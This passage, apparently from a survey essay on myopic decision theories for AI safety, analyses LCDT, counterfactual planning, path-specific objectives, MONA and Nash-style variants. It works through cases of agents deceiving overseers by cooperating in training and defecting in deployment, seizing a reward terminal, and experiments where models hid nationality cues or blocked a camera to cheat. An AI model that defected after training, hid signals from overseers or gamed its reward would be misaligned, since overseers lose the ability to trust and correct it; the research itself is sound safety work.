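CDT's recommendation is harder to settle once the agent has reached a decision point. Schwarz explains that the driver's reasoning will lead him to the same choice at both exits, but choosing now does not obviously cause him to choose the same way later. One approach is to treat the choice at the other decision point as fixed and look for a plan that the agent would have no reason to abandon.

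Suppose the agent in the deception problem expects to cooperate with probability *c* at the other point. It reaches deployment only if it cooperates in training, so on the usual weighting deployment is *c* times as likely as training. Cooperating in training gives up 1 for a later gain of 4(1 − *c*), and cooperating in deployment gives up 4. The agent should therefore cooperate if

4(1 − *c*) − 1 > 4*c*

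which holds when *c* is below 3/8, and defect if *c* is above 3/8. The only stable value is 3/8, which again means defecting with probability 5/8. Schwarz objects to this kind of solution in the driver's case. At the stable value, the driver is indifferent between all his options, so it is unclear how he could be certain of choosing that particular probability. He also disputes the weighting.

The correction does not save CDT as a safeguard, since an agent that defects with probability 5/8 still cooperates more than a third of the time. The results are worse with more decision points. If the agent cooperates with probability *c* at each, its expected utility in advance is

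1 + 3*c*^N − 4*c*^(N+M)

and the best value of *c* satisfies *c*^M = 3N / 4(N + M). With one training point and ten deployment points, the agent should defect with probability only about 0.24 each time. Shimi and Hubinger thought the probability might approach 1 when deployment points greatly outnumber training points. In the best advance plan it falls towards 0 instead, because an agent with many chances to defect later can afford to be cautious at each one.

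An LCDT agent defects unless it is certain that it is in training. In training, the result of its act depends on the overseer, another agent. The LCDT agent cuts that link from its model, so it is indifferent to what it does there. In deployment there is no overseer, so defecting earns 4 directly. With one training point and one deployment point, if the agent thinks it is in training with probability *t*, defecting appears better than cooperating by 4(1 − *t*). It actually defects at the first training point, earns 1 and goes no further.

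In a comment beneath the post, Hubinger explained that LCDT is meant to make an agent defect in deployment if and only if it defects in training. Designers could then adjust the agent until it behaves well in training and rely on it to behave well in deployment. LCDT does not tell them what adjustments to make, and one of the authors acknowledged that he did not know how to correct bad incentives once training had revealed them.

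### What the agent gives up

The cuts rule out much more than asking a colleague to open a door. An LCDT agent also sees no point in telling a human the answer to a question if the answer is useful only because someone will act on it. Shimi and Hubinger accept this limitation.

Holtman suggested two further tests that show how much the loss of performance under LCDT depends on the task. In the first, a nearby human provides the agent's reward. The agent believes that nothing it does can affect the human's decision, so all its options seem equally good, and it becomes useless for achieving economic goals. In the second, a sensor provides the reward, and the people nearby are bystanders. If the graph does not mark the sensor as an agent, LCDT may work very well. The agent can pursue the reward by physical means and has less reason to deceive the bystanders into helping.

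He concluded that LCDT could be a useful part of a safe design but would not suppress deception completely. He thought that limiting how far ahead a system plans, or making it care very little about later rewards, would be equally useful and imperfect. Hubinger replied to worries of this kind that he did not need LCDT to produce a good general-purpose agent, as long as an LCDT agent could imitate one.

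### Imitation and simulation

The proposal is to give an LCDT agent the goal of doing what HCH would do. The agent uses its model of HCH to predict the next action, then takes that action itself. It does not need to influence anyone, because its utility depends on whether its own action matches the prediction. The graph has the same structure as in the basic imitation problem, where LCDT loses nothing.

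HCH does not exist, so nobody can collect examples of its behaviour for a program to copy. This is why Shimi and Hubinger speak of simulating systems as well as imitating them. One of them argued in the comments that simulation is more powerful than imitation learning, since a simulator can model an ideal process that nobody has observed. A designer could have the agent simulate an adviser wiser than any real person, if the agent had a good enough model of how people think.

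A reader asked how such an agent could be myopic when the humans in HCH would think about the long-term consequences of their advice. The author replied by distinguishing the simulator from the system it simulates. A program that imitates a chess player has to work out the player's plans to predict the next move, but it gains nothing if the player wins. Similarly, the simulator may reason about the distant future to work out what HCH would do, without choosing its own action for the sake of that future.

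A simulator with longer-term aims could try to make its later work easier, for example by giving answers that lead people to ask more predictable questions. An LCDT agent has no reason to do this, because in its model the answers do not affect what people ask. Shimi and Hubinger thought this would be useful for systems that simulate many people or processes depending on their input, which is one way to think of language models.

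An LCDT agent that faithfully imitates a deceptive adviser will still produce deceptive output. Hubinger's co-author wrote that Hubinger would probably consider HCH safe from deception, but that he himself was less convinced. They argued that LCDT would help even if HCH turned out to be deceptive, because the simulator would not add deceptive aims of its own and would have no reason to hide how the simulation worked from people who examined it.

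They also expected the simulation to be easier to understand than a program simply trained to act like HCH, because the agent would need a causal model with identifiable parts for the humans in HCH to predict it well. Joe Collman, who wrote many of the comments, asked what would stop the agent from treating HCH as a single opaque component that turns data into an answer. One author replied that an agent would probably have to break the human down into smaller parts to perform well, and that a causal model is easier to interpret than a neural network because it shows what depends on what. Collman thought a learned causal model could be just as hard to follow. LCDT restricts only how the agent uses its model, so it doesn't guarantee that the model will be easy to understand.

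HCH consists of humans who consult copies of themselves, so Holtman worried that a small error in the model of one human could grow as each copy relied on the next. Collman was less concerned, as long as the model was not overconfident, because the uncertainty would then increase from copy to copy and the agent could at least take it into account.

Collman mainly questioned how much LCDT contributed. If designers already had a safe simulation of HCH, he argued, LCDT would be little more than a wrapper around it, and finding such a simulation might be as hard as finding a safe agent. Hubinger answered that the hard part was running the simulation efficiently, because the agent has to search for good shortcuts and decide how to divide its computing power between methods. A CDT agent that did this could make its task easier by altering HCH, as it does in the test problem, and he knew of no theory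 other than LCDT that would let an agent search safely.

But the search may create agents. An accurate simulation of a human could contain parts that reason and choose, and the LCDT agent would then assume that it could not influence them. It would misjudge any adjustment whose effects ran through those parts, and so might fail to improve the simulation. Hubinger agreed that this was a real concern. He suggested that an LCDT agent would try to simulate HCH without creating agents inside the simulation, which he thought would be safer, but he accepted that there might be no efficient way to do this.

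## Other ways of cutting the agent's influence on others

LCDT removes the arrow into each later agent's decision node and uses that agent's average response instead. A designer could cut a different arrow or replace the average response with something else. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* considers two alternatives that cut fewer or more arrows and rejects both. Related designs came from work on stop buttons, question-answering systems and recommendation algorithms.

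### Letting influence pass through a few agents

LCDT[N] cuts the arrow into a decision node only if the path from the chooser has already passed through N other decision nodes. When N is 0, influence stops before the first agent, so LCDT[0] is LCDT. Raising N leaves more of the graph intact. If a graph has five decision nodes downstream of the chooser, no path can pass through five and then reach a sixth, so LCDT[5] cuts nothing and agrees with ordinary CDT.

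The rival is the only downstream agent in the market example, so N = 1 is enough to give the same result as CDT. LCDT[1] keeps the arrow from the seller's act to the rival's choice, so the seller goes east.

Shimi and Hubinger concluded that an agent already deceives under LCDT[1], which weakens the case for using intermediate values of N to let an agent do more useful work without giving it a reason to deceive. In the iterated imitation problem with only two rounds, the human's last choice responds directly to the agent's first answer. LCDT[1] keeps that link, so the agent gets the first round wrong on purpose, as a CDT agent would.

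LCDT[1] also modifies itself in every test problem that allows it, except basic imitation. In the HCH problem, arrows run directly from the self-modification node to the humans in the agent's model of HCH, so an LCDT[1] agent rewrites them just as a CDT agent does.

Lying to an overseer influences only one person, so a limit on longer chains of influence doesn't prevent it. A higher N doesn't always make the model more accurate either. For example, LCDT keeps the arrow from the rival to the porter who follows him to market, but LCDT[1] cuts it because the path from the seller has already passed through the rival. Under LCDT[1], the seller would expect the rival to respond to her and the porter to stop following him.

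In the comments, Collman suggested using numbers differently, by giving each LCDT agent a rank and having it ignore its influence on everyone except LCDT agents of higher rank. He hoped this might let an agent safely create certain kinds of helper, but thought it probably would not work.

### Cutting the links between other agents

Symmetric CDT (SCDT) cuts every arrow between decision nodes, including those between two other agents. An SCDT agent therefore assumes not only that it cannot influence anyone, as an LCDT agent does, but also that nobody else can, as if everyone followed LCDT. It assigns fixed probabilities to each later agent's choices by averaging over priors for the choices that come before.

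The two theories agree in the market example because both cut the only arrow between decision nodes, which runs from the seller to the rival. With the prior used earlier, both assign probability 0.76 to the rival being in the east and recommend that the seller go west.

They differ when there is a second downstream agent. Suppose the seller needs the porter to unload her heavy goods. She earns 20 if the porter is in her market and the rival is not, 3 if she stays at home, and nothing otherwise. The porter always goes where the rival goes, so she can't earn anything by travelling and should stay at home.

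Let *b* be the rival's choice and *c* the porter's. LCDT calculates

EU(*a*) = Σ q(*b*) P(*c* | *b*) U(*a*, *b*, *c*)

while symmetric CDT calculates

EU(*a*) = Σ q(*b*) r(*c*) U(*a*, *b*, *c*)

where the sums run over both men's choices and r(*c*) = Σ q(*b*) P(*c* | *b*) is the porter's average probability of making choice *c*.

Under LCDT, the two men are never in different markets, so each trip is worth 0 and the seller stays at home. Symmetric CDT gives each man the same 0.76 probability of going east as LCDT does, but it wrongly treats their choices as independent. The probability that the rival goes east and the porter goes west is then 0.76 × 0.24, or about 0.18, which makes a trip west look worth about 3.65, and a trip east looks equally good. The seller therefore sets out with her heavy goods and earns nothing.

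This matters for HCH because the people in it constantly act on one another's questions and answers. Suppose a human in HCH checks a translation by picking one of its three sentences at random and asking a copy of himself to translate it back. He approves the translation if the result matches the original. The copy always translates correctly, so HCH always approves. In the symmetric model, the copy's reply no longer depends on which sentence it received. The reply then matches only one time in three, so an agent imitating HCH would reject the translation.

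Shimi and Hubinger rejected symmetric CDT for this reason. LCDT avoids the problem. The imitating agent has no influence on HCH, so LCDT cuts none of the arrows inside HCH.

### Planning in an edited world

In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) had already proposed a general method that includes designs like LCDT. The agent chooses its act in an edited copy of its model, called the planning world, then performs it in the real world. Holtman later described LCDT agents as one kind of counterfactual planner.

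One of his own designs has an input terminal through which people can correct the agent's reward function. Suppose the current function gives a reward of 1 for each paperclip. The agent can use its next step to make 10 paperclips, or to seize the terminal and enter a function that gives a reward of 10^10000 at every step. If the agent plans with an accurate model, it will seize the terminal.

Holtman changes the planning world so that the current reward function scores all later steps, whatever anyone types into the terminal. The agent would then gain nothing by seizing the terminal and would lose 10 paperclips, so it makes paperclips instead. The real terminal still works, so when people enter a new reward function, the agent uses that function in its next planning world.

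This edit changes the software the agent expects to be running later and leaves the physical world alone, whereas LCDT changes how other people respond. In his comments on LCDT, Holtman argued that a planning world in which the agent runs different software is more plausible and internally consistent than one in which other people respond differently.

But leaving people's responses intact also leaves some reasons to manipulate them. Another of Holtman's designs has a stop button that does nothing in the planning world, so the agent has no direct reason to stop anyone from pressing it. He points out that the agent might still plan to threaten people into making paperclips. If those threats work better in its model once it has blocked access to the button, it has an indirect reason to do so. LCDT would remove this reason, because it cuts the arrow from the threat to people's choices.

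Holtman also suggested a different way to build an LCDT-like agent: keep the arrows into later decision nodes and cut the arrows out of them. In the market example, the rival in the model would still respond to the seller, but her earnings would no longer depend on him. They would depend on a new node containing a forecast of his choice:

seller's act → rival's choice

forecast of rival's choice → seller's earnings

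The forecast can use earlier events. If a flood has closed the east road, the forecast can place the rival in the west. Holtman found a forecast easier to picture than averaging over a prior, and it does not require the seller to have a prior over her own act. This works only if the forecast does not depend on her act or anything the act affects. If the forecast used the tracks of her cart, she could influence it by choosing where to drive.

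### Cutting the first link

An oracle, in this literature, is an AI system that answers questions about the future. Its answers can affect the events they predict:

answer → what people read → people's choices → outcome

An oracle rewarded for accuracy may therefore prefer a self-fulfilling prophecy. Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed the counterfactual oracle to prevent this. Their system sometimes erases the answer before anyone sees it, and the oracle looks for the answer that would be most accurate if nobody read it. In Holtman's version, the erasure happens only in the planning world, where people always see a blank screen.

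Holtman observed that LCDT breaks the last link in the causal chain leading to a person's choice, while a counterfactual oracle breaks the first. This difference can change the oracle's answer. Suppose someone asks whether a bank will survive the month. The bank survives with probability 0.9 if customers read that it will survive, 0.05 if they read that it will fail, because they then withdraw their money, and 0.85 if they see a blank screen. An LCDT oracle also needs a prior over its own answers, which here gives each answer a probability of 0.5.

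| Answer | Chance of being right under CDT | Under LCDT | With a blank screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank will survive | 0.90 | 0.475 | 0.85 |
| The bank will fail | 0.95 | 0.525 | 0.15 |

Only the counterfactual oracle predicts survival. The CDT oracle predicts failure because its prediction helps cause it. The LCDT oracle ignores that effect, but it also predicts failure because its prior gives a good chance that customers have already read a prediction of failure.

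Cutting the first link also removes the answer's other effects on the world. That suits a system that only makes predictions, but it would be useless for an agent that had to move goods to market. Also, if people always see the real answers, the oracle has no records of how they behave without one. Armstrong and O'Rorke's random erasures would supply some. Holtman suggests also using occasions when people read an answer to an unrelated question, since that answer told them no more than a blank screen would have. Neither remedy helps if people who see a blank screen ask a second oracle instead.

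### Protecting a chosen variable

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, let designers choose variables that the agent should not use as a means to an end. They call such a variable delicate if it is hard to write a good reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. A user's political opinions are an example. Their method scores an act only on the effects that reach the agent's utility without passing through the delicate variable.

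To do this, the designers pick a baseline act, written *ā*. Let Z be the delicate variable and Z(*ā*) the value it would have had if the agent had taken the baseline act. Leaving out a constant, the agent maximises

EU(*a*) = E[U(*a*, Z(*ā*))]

Everything else in the model responds to the real act *a*. No permitted path from the act to the utility goes through Z, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on Z.

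In one worked example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1. The short way would earn 10, but a person is blocking it. The agent can push him into the river, which earns nothing in itself, and then take the short way. An ordinary agent pushes him and gets 10.

Farquhar and colleagues treat the person's position as delicate and hold it at its current value, which is also what it would be if the agent did nothing. In the model, pushing him no longer clears the path, so the short way earns no reward. The agent therefore has no reason to push him and takes the long way for a reward of 1. If he falls into the river by accident, his current position becomes the river, and the agent takes the short way.

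The same method works in the market if the seller treats the rival's choice as the delicate variable.

| Rule | Probability that the rival goes east | West | East | Home | Real average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT or LCDT[1] | 0.2 if she trades, 0.9 if not | 2 | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| LCDT or symmetric CDT | 0.76 | 7.6 | 2.4 | 3 | 2 |
| Path-specific, baseline of staying at home | 0.9 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
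| Path-specific, baseline of going west or east | 0.2 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 8 |

In this example, a baseline act has the same effect as an LCDT prior that gives that act a probability of 1. But a prior is supposed to describe what the agent is likely to do, so it can be wrong, whereas a baseline is a standard of comparison, so designers can choose an act that the agent would never take. The prior may also produce a response that fits no act. Here it has the rival going east with probability 0.76, which is not how the rival would respond to anything the seller could do.

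The methods also protect different things. LCDT covers every node that the graph marks as a decision, while a path-specific objective covers only the variables that designers name, which may include a sensor or the machinery that delivers the reward. If designers name a colleague's political views, for example, the agent has no incentive to change them but could still ask her to open a door.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate the value the delicate variable would have taken. Designers can simulate a policy they trust, use a rule for how the variable normally changes, or keep it at its present value. Everitt and colleagues' redesigned recommender takes the third approach by predicting clicks from the user's original opinions.

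Beyond a single time step, designers cannot learn from experiments alone what would happen if the agent's influence on a person were cut, because nobody can observe that person reacting to the baseline act while the rest of the world reacts to a different act. Designers also need a simulator or further assumptions about how the variables depend on one another.

The team tested the approach on a simulated recommendation system with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users grew fonder of the topics they saw. All three estimates slowed the change in users' preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and none added more than 15% to the training time. Preferences still drifted, but they drifted somewhat even under random recommendations. Removing the agent's incentive to change a variable is therefore enough only if the agent is unlikely to do harm by accident.

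### Cutting the link to later rewards

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, apply a related cut to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. An ordinary system learns to maximise its present and future rewards together. Under MONA, each step maximises only

immediate reward + approval

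where the approval comes from an overseer who judges how useful the step will be later on. The system can still make long-term plans, but only by taking steps whose value the overseer can foresee.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no control incentive on later states or rewards. It does have one on its current approval, so it may still try to fool the overseer within a single step. LCDT, by contrast, removes the reason to fool the overseer but also leaves the agent indifferent to the overseer's approval.

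In one experiment, a language model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one based on the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A model with ordinary training learned to hint at nationality, for example by describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Its performance fell sharply when the experimenters changed the nationality on the applications, while the performance of a model trained with MONA changed little.

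The cheating returned when the experimenters had a frozen model, one no longer learning, make the loan decision and based approval on the outcome. The model in training learned to signal the nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen model picked it up. MONA had cut the link to the agent's own later rewards, but the frozen model still responded to the agent's act, and the reward depended on that response. If the graph marked the frozen model as a decision node, LCDT would also cut the link from the agent's act to the frozen model.

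*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examines how the approval should be made, using another of the MONA tasks. An agent has to push one box into a hole while a camera watches. If it blocks the camera with another box, it can push in both and score twice. In the original team's released data, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time after ordinary training. After MONA training it never cheated, and it did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. The MONA result relied on exact approval, calculated from a policy already known to be good.

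A real overseer would have to estimate, so Heath replaced the exact approval with predictions from models trained on examples. In the best of these runs, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributed the low success rate mainly to too little training, since the run lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. An agent that rarely completes the task has had little chance to discover the cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

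## The Nash variants, which assume that other agents are hostile

In all the theories so far, the rival chooses a market for his own reasons, and the seller tries to predict his choice. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* also describes two variants in which the rival wants the seller to do badly. Under Nash LCDT (NLCDT), the agent cuts its causal paths to other agents, as in LCDT, and then assumes that they will make the choices that give it the least utility. Under Nash CDT (NCDT), the other agents also try to minimize the agent's utility, but the agent can still influence them, so they can see what it does and then pick the most harmful response. Both variants assume hostility only in agents downstream of the act. In the basic imitation problem, the human's choice is not downstream, so both variants predict it as CDT does.

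Shimi and Hubinger defined the variants in words and gave no formulas. One reading of Nash LCDT is

min over *q* of max over *a* of Σ *q*(*b*) U(*a*, *b*)

Here the hostile agent fixes a probability *q*(*b*) for each of its choices, and the chooser takes the best act against those probabilities. The hostile agent sets them so that even the best act is worth as little as possible. In Nash CDT the chooser goes first:

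max over *a* of min over *b* of U(*a*, *b*)

Nash LCDT can be read in other ways. For example, the rival might choose the market that does the most harm on average, given the seller's prior over her own acts. If her prior is 0.5 for west, 0.3 for east and 0.2 for staying at home, he would go west, which leaves her 3.6 on average, compared with 5.6 if he went east. But a seller who worked this out would go east and expect to earn the full 10, which is an odd result for a theory meant to assume that other agents are hostile. The first reading also fits Shimi and Hubinger's remark that hostile agents would choose a "uniform policy", which gives every option the same probability.

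### The market with a hostile rival

Under Nash LCDT, suppose the rival goes east with probability *q*. A trip west is worth 10*q* to the seller, a trip east is worth 10(1 − *q*), and staying at home is worth 3. The better trip is always worth at least 5, and exactly 5 only when *q* is one half, so a hostile rival goes to each market with equal probability. The seller then values each trip at 5 and rules out staying at home, but she has no reason to prefer one market to the other.

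Under Nash CDT, the rival sees her cart leave and follows it. Both trips are worth nothing, so she stays at home for 3.

The rival does more harm the later he has to commit himself. If he had to announce one market and stick to it, she would go to the other and earn 10. If he can commit to a coin toss, she expects 5, and if he can watch her first, she gets 3. The same ordering holds in general. For any act *a* and any probabilities *q*,

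min over *b* of U(*a*, *b*) ≤ Σ *q*(*b*) U(*a*, *b*) ≤ max over *a′* of Σ *q*(*b*) U(*a′*, *b*)

The first step holds because an average is never below its smallest term, and the second holds because the best act is at least as good as *a*. This is true for every act and every *q*, so the value under Nash CDT never exceeds the value under Nash LCDT.

The real rival is not hostile. He goes east with probability 0.2 if she trades and 0.9 if she stays at home, whatever theory she follows. The table compares the earnings each theory leads her to expect with her actual average earnings. LCDT and symmetric CDT use the same prior as before.

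| Theory | Assumption about the rival | Choice | Expected earnings | Real average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT or LCDT[1] | Responds as he really does | East | 8 | 8 |
| LCDT or symmetric CDT | East with probability 0.76 | West | 7.6 | 2 |
| Path-specific, baseline of staying at home | East with probability 0.9 | West | 9 | 2 |
| Path-specific, baseline of trading | East with probability 0.2 | East | 8 | 8 |
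| Nash LCDT | East with probability 0.5 | West or east | 5 | 2 or 8 |
| Nash CDT | Follows her | Home | 3 | 3 |

Nash CDT guarantees that the seller earns at least what she expects, whatever the rival does, because she has already assumed the worst reply to her act. Nash LCDT also assumes a hostile rival but gives no such guarantee. If she breaks the tie by going west, she expects 5 and earns 2. Her expectation of 5 is correct only if the rival actually splits evenly, or if she picks her market by tossing a coin, which earns her 5 on average against the real rival too.

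### Indifference

Shimi and Hubinger object that an agent following Nash LCDT is indifferent between actions in several of their test problems, which makes its behavior unpredictable. They add that its paranoia would make the agent uncompetitive, and that Nash CDT has the same problems or worse ones.

A matching task shows how the indifference arises. The chooser names one of *k* options, another agent then names one, and the chooser earns 1 if they match. Under Nash LCDT, the hostile agent minimizes the probability of its most likely option by giving each option a probability of 1/*k*, so every act is worth 1/*k*. Under Nash CDT, the hostile agent hears the chooser's option and names a different one, so every act is worth 0.

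Suppose there are three options and the other agent names the first one 70% of the time, whatever it hears. Under both CDT and LCDT, the chooser should name the first option, which is worth 0.7. The Nash variants replace what the chooser knows about the other agent with an assumption about its motives, so the 70% has no effect and the three options tie. A chooser who breaks the tie at random will match only one time in three.

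According to Shimi and Hubinger, hostile agents choose a uniform policy in three of their problems: approval from a human, the same problem with self-modification, and imitating HCH with self-modification. This is wrong for the approval problem, because a human who approved half the time would give the agent an expected utility of 0.5, while one who always withheld approval would give it 0. A uniform policy would be worst for the agent only if the human had to reward one of the two answers, which would turn the problem into a matching task. The agent is still indifferent between the answers, since both are worth 0 when the human never approves.

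In the HCH problem, the agent decides whether to modify itself, and later earns 1 if its action matches HCH's. Both later actions are downstream of the first decision. If the agent's later self and HCH are both hostile, they pick different actions and never match. HCH needs a uniform policy only if it is hostile while the later self is trying to match it. In either case, an agent following Nash LCDT sees no benefit in modifying itself.

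LCDT is also indifferent in all three problems, so they are weak evidence that assuming hostility makes choices worse. The matching task is a better test because LCDT can use what it knows about the other agent there, while Nash LCDT cannot.

Work on planning under uncertainty offers one way to break such ties. Policies with the same worst case can differ in every other case, so *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) calls a policy best-effort if no other policy does better in some possible case without doing worse in another. Suppose the agent in the approval problem thinks that the human either never approves or approves only the right answer. Both answers have a worst case of 0, but the right answer does better if the human approves it and no worse if the human never approves. An agent following Nash CDT could therefore use this rule to choose the right answer.

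The rule does not help Nash LCDT in the same problem. With the link cut, the human is equally likely to approve either answer, so the two answers do equally well in every case. The rule also does not settle the matching task under either variant, because each option does better than the others against some behaviour and worse against others.

The Nash variants have an advantage over CDT in the iterated imitation problem, where an agent following CDT gives nine wrong answers so that the human will copy it in the last round. An agent following a Nash variant assumes that the human is hostile and won't copy it, whatever it did before. It therefore expects the last round to be worth the same whether its earlier answers were right or wrong, so it has no reason to lose points in the earlier rounds.

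### Maximin and the name "Nash"

Nash CDT applies the maximin rule, which is to choose the act whose worst outcome is best. The rule is standard advice for zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. If the rival's utility were the seller's with the sign reversed, his best reply to each of her acts would also be the reply that hurt her most. Backward induction would then give her the response function that Nash CDT assumes, and ordinary CDT would also recommend that she go home.

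Players of zero-sum games can often do better by choosing at random. Suppose the seller tosses a coin to decide between west and east, and the rival knows about the coin but cannot see how it lands. Whichever market he picks, she is in the other one half the time, so she is guaranteed 5 on average. Von Neumann's minimax theorem says that this always works out evenly in a finite zero-sum game. Writing *p*(*a*) for the probability that she gives to each act,

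max over *p* of min over *b* of Σ *p*(*a*) U(*a*, *b*) = min over *q* of max over *a* of Σ *q*(*b*) U(*a*, *b*)

The right-hand side is the formula for Nash LCDT, so it makes no difference who commits first, as long as each side commits only to probabilities. The gap between 5 and 3 appears when the rival can see the act itself. If he watches her cart leave, the coin has already landed, so randomizing doesn't protect her.

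A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which nobody could do better by changing only their own. If the seller and a hostile rival both toss coins, they are in equilibrium. The name Nash LCDT fits only partly, because the theory supplies just the rival's half of the equilibrium. Against a rival who splits evenly, the seller does as well by always going west as by tossing a coin, but a hostile rival would respond to that habit by going west every day. Grand-Clément (2026) notes in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that, in zero-sum games generally, the best replies to an equilibrium strategy include another equilibrium strategy but may also include other strategies.

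The name "Nash" is misleading in games that are not zero-sum. A Nash equilibrium requires each player to do as well as possible by their own standards, which may not involve harming anyone. If the colleague by the door enjoys being helpful, it would be an equilibrium for you to ask her to open it and for her to do so. Both Nash variants instead model her as hostile, which would mean she acts against her own wishes.

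### Worst cases over a set of probabilities

A person can prepare for the worst without believing that anyone is hostile. She may simply not know which probabilities to use. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, gave this kind of caution a precise form. The decision-maker has a set C of probability distributions, or priors, over the facts that she is unsure of. She values each act by its expected utility under the least favourable prior in the set, and chooses the act with the highest value:

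V(*a*) = min over *q* in C of Σ *q*(*b*) U(*a*, *b*)

The set C represents different degrees of caution. If C contains a single prior, the rule is ordinary expected utility. If C contains every possible prior, both trips to market are worth 0 to the seller and she stays at home, as under Nash CDT. This happens even if the rival doesn't see her cart, because she judges each trip by a different prior, which has the same effect as letting him reply to each trip separately.

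The rule could also help a seller who follows LCDT but does not know which prior to use over her own acts. Depending on that prior, LCDT puts the probability that the rival goes east anywhere between 0.2 and 0.9. She could treat this whole range as C. Under the rule, going west would then be worth 2, going east 1 and staying at home 3, so she would stay at home. That is safer than going west because of a bad prior, but it gives up the 8 she could have earned by going east.

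*Objective and Subjective Rationality* distinguishes two standards for choosing one act over another. The choice is objectively rational if the act is at least as good under every prior in the set, and subjectively rational if its lowest expected utility is at least as high. If the seller's range for the probability of the rival going east were only 0.4 to 0.6, either trip would be worth at least 4, and both would beat staying at home by the stricter, objective standard. With the range from 0.2 to 0.9, staying at home wins only by the subjective standard, because each trip is better under some of the priors.

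Gilboa and Schmeidler also worked out which preferences fit the formula. One of their conditions, uncertainty aversion, is that someone who finds two acts equally good must find a random mixture of them at least as good as either. If C contains every prior, the seller values each trip at 0. A coin toss between the trips is worth 5 wherever the rival goes, so she prefers it even to staying at home.

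This conflicts with independence, a standard condition of expected utility theory, which says that mixing two acts with the same third act should never reverse a preference between them. With every prior in C, the seller prefers staying at home to going west. But mixing each of these acts half and half with going east reverses her preference. The mixture of west and east is worth 5, while the mixture of home and east is worth only 1.5, because the rival might be in the east.

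Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore require independence only when the third act is constant, giving the same result whatever the facts are. They call this condition certainty-independence. Staying at home is a constant act, since it gives 3 wherever the rival goes, so it cannot make up for a bad result elsewhere. They proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certainty-independence, uncertainty aversion and the usual conditions chooses as if by the formula. Unless the person is indifferent between all acts, the preferences also determine the set C uniquely.

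### Rectangularity: whether nature sees the action

Engineers face the same question about order when they plan for uncertain environments. In a Markov decision process, an agent moves between states and collects rewards, and its action in each state determines the probabilities of the next state. In a robust Markov decision process, the agent knows only that these probabilities lie in some set, and it looks for the policy with the best worst case. Researchers call the imaginary opponent who picks the worst probabilities "nature" or "the adversary".

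Nature's options depend on the set's rectangularity. A set is s-rectangular if nature can choose the probabilities for each state independently of the other states, and (s,a)-rectangular if nature can also choose them separately for each action within a state. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024), following Le Tallec, explains that an (s,a)-rectangular set in effect lets nature see the action before choosing, while an s-rectangular set makes nature commit first, which generally leads to less cautious policies.

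Grand-Clément uses a small example with the same structure as the seller's two trips. From a starting state, one action leads to a good state with probability *p* and the other does so with probability 1 − *p*. Otherwise, the agent ends up in a bad state. The good state gives a reward of 1, the bad state gives 0, and both lead back to the start. If nature has to use the same value of *p* for both actions, an agent that chooses by tossing a coin reaches the good state half the time. If nature could set the two probabilities separately, it would make both actions lead to the bad state every time.

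Grand-Clément turns each kind of problem into a game. In the (s,a)-rectangular game, the players take turns, as they do in Nash CDT. The agent's action leads to an intermediate state that records it, and the adversary then chooses the probabilities for what comes next. In the s-rectangular game, the players move at the same time, which corresponds to Nash LCDT.

The difference also determines whether randomising is worthwhile. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) reports that an (s,a)-rectangular problem always has an optimal policy that takes a definite action in each state. Nature can respond to each action separately, so the agent gains nothing by randomising. With an s-rectangular set, the agent may have to randomise, and *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) cites a case in which every optimal policy does so.

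In a numerical example from *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), two of the unknown probabilities must be equal. If nature sees the agent's last action, it can set both to 0.9 after one action and 0.1 after the other, which limits the expected reward to 55. Otherwise, it must choose a value without knowing the action.

The rival's advance commitment protects the seller only if it binds him to the same probabilities whatever she does. If he commits before dawn to following her cart, he harms her as much as if he decided after seeing it.

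How long a commitment lasts also matters. Suppose the rival must choose one market for a ten-day season and cannot randomise. The seller can go west on the first day and see whether he is there. She then knows where he will be for the other nine days and can earn 10 on each. If he can commit to a daily coin toss instead, she learns nothing useful from the first day and averages 5 throughout. Grand-Clément states the general result that, for s-rectangular sets, the agent may gain by remembering the past if nature cannot choose mixtures of its options, but need not remember it if the set is closed, bounded and contains all such mixtures.

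In that second case, the value is also the same whether nature or the agent commits to its policy first, much as in von Neumann's theorem. The order can matter when the agent cannot fully observe its state. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (2024) gives an example in which the best achievable value depends on which of them commits first, even though the set is rectangular in one sense.

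### When to assume the worst

Worst-case reasoning is sound when the other agent's interests are opposed to the chooser's. In a penalty kick, the goalkeeper wants the kicker to miss, so the kicker loses little by assuming that the keeper will make the best use of whatever he can see. Many game-playing programs treat their opponents this way. The assumption can also be reasonable when the chooser knows little about the other agent and could not bear a very bad result, because Nash CDT's guarantee holds whatever the other agent wants.

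Often the chooser has a fair idea of how others will respond but doubts the exact figures. Users of robust Markov decision processes then usually estimate the probabilities from data and let nature choose any probabilities within a limited distance of the estimate. The seller could do the same with the rival's response function. If each of her estimated probabilities may be wrong by up to 0.1, the rival goes west with probability at least 0.7 when she trades, so going east is worth at least 7 and remains her best choice. She would stay at home only if the margin of error were above 0.5. One of Grand-Clément's exercises shows that if the set nature chooses from contains the true probabilities with probability 0.95, the guaranteed average holds with at least that probability.

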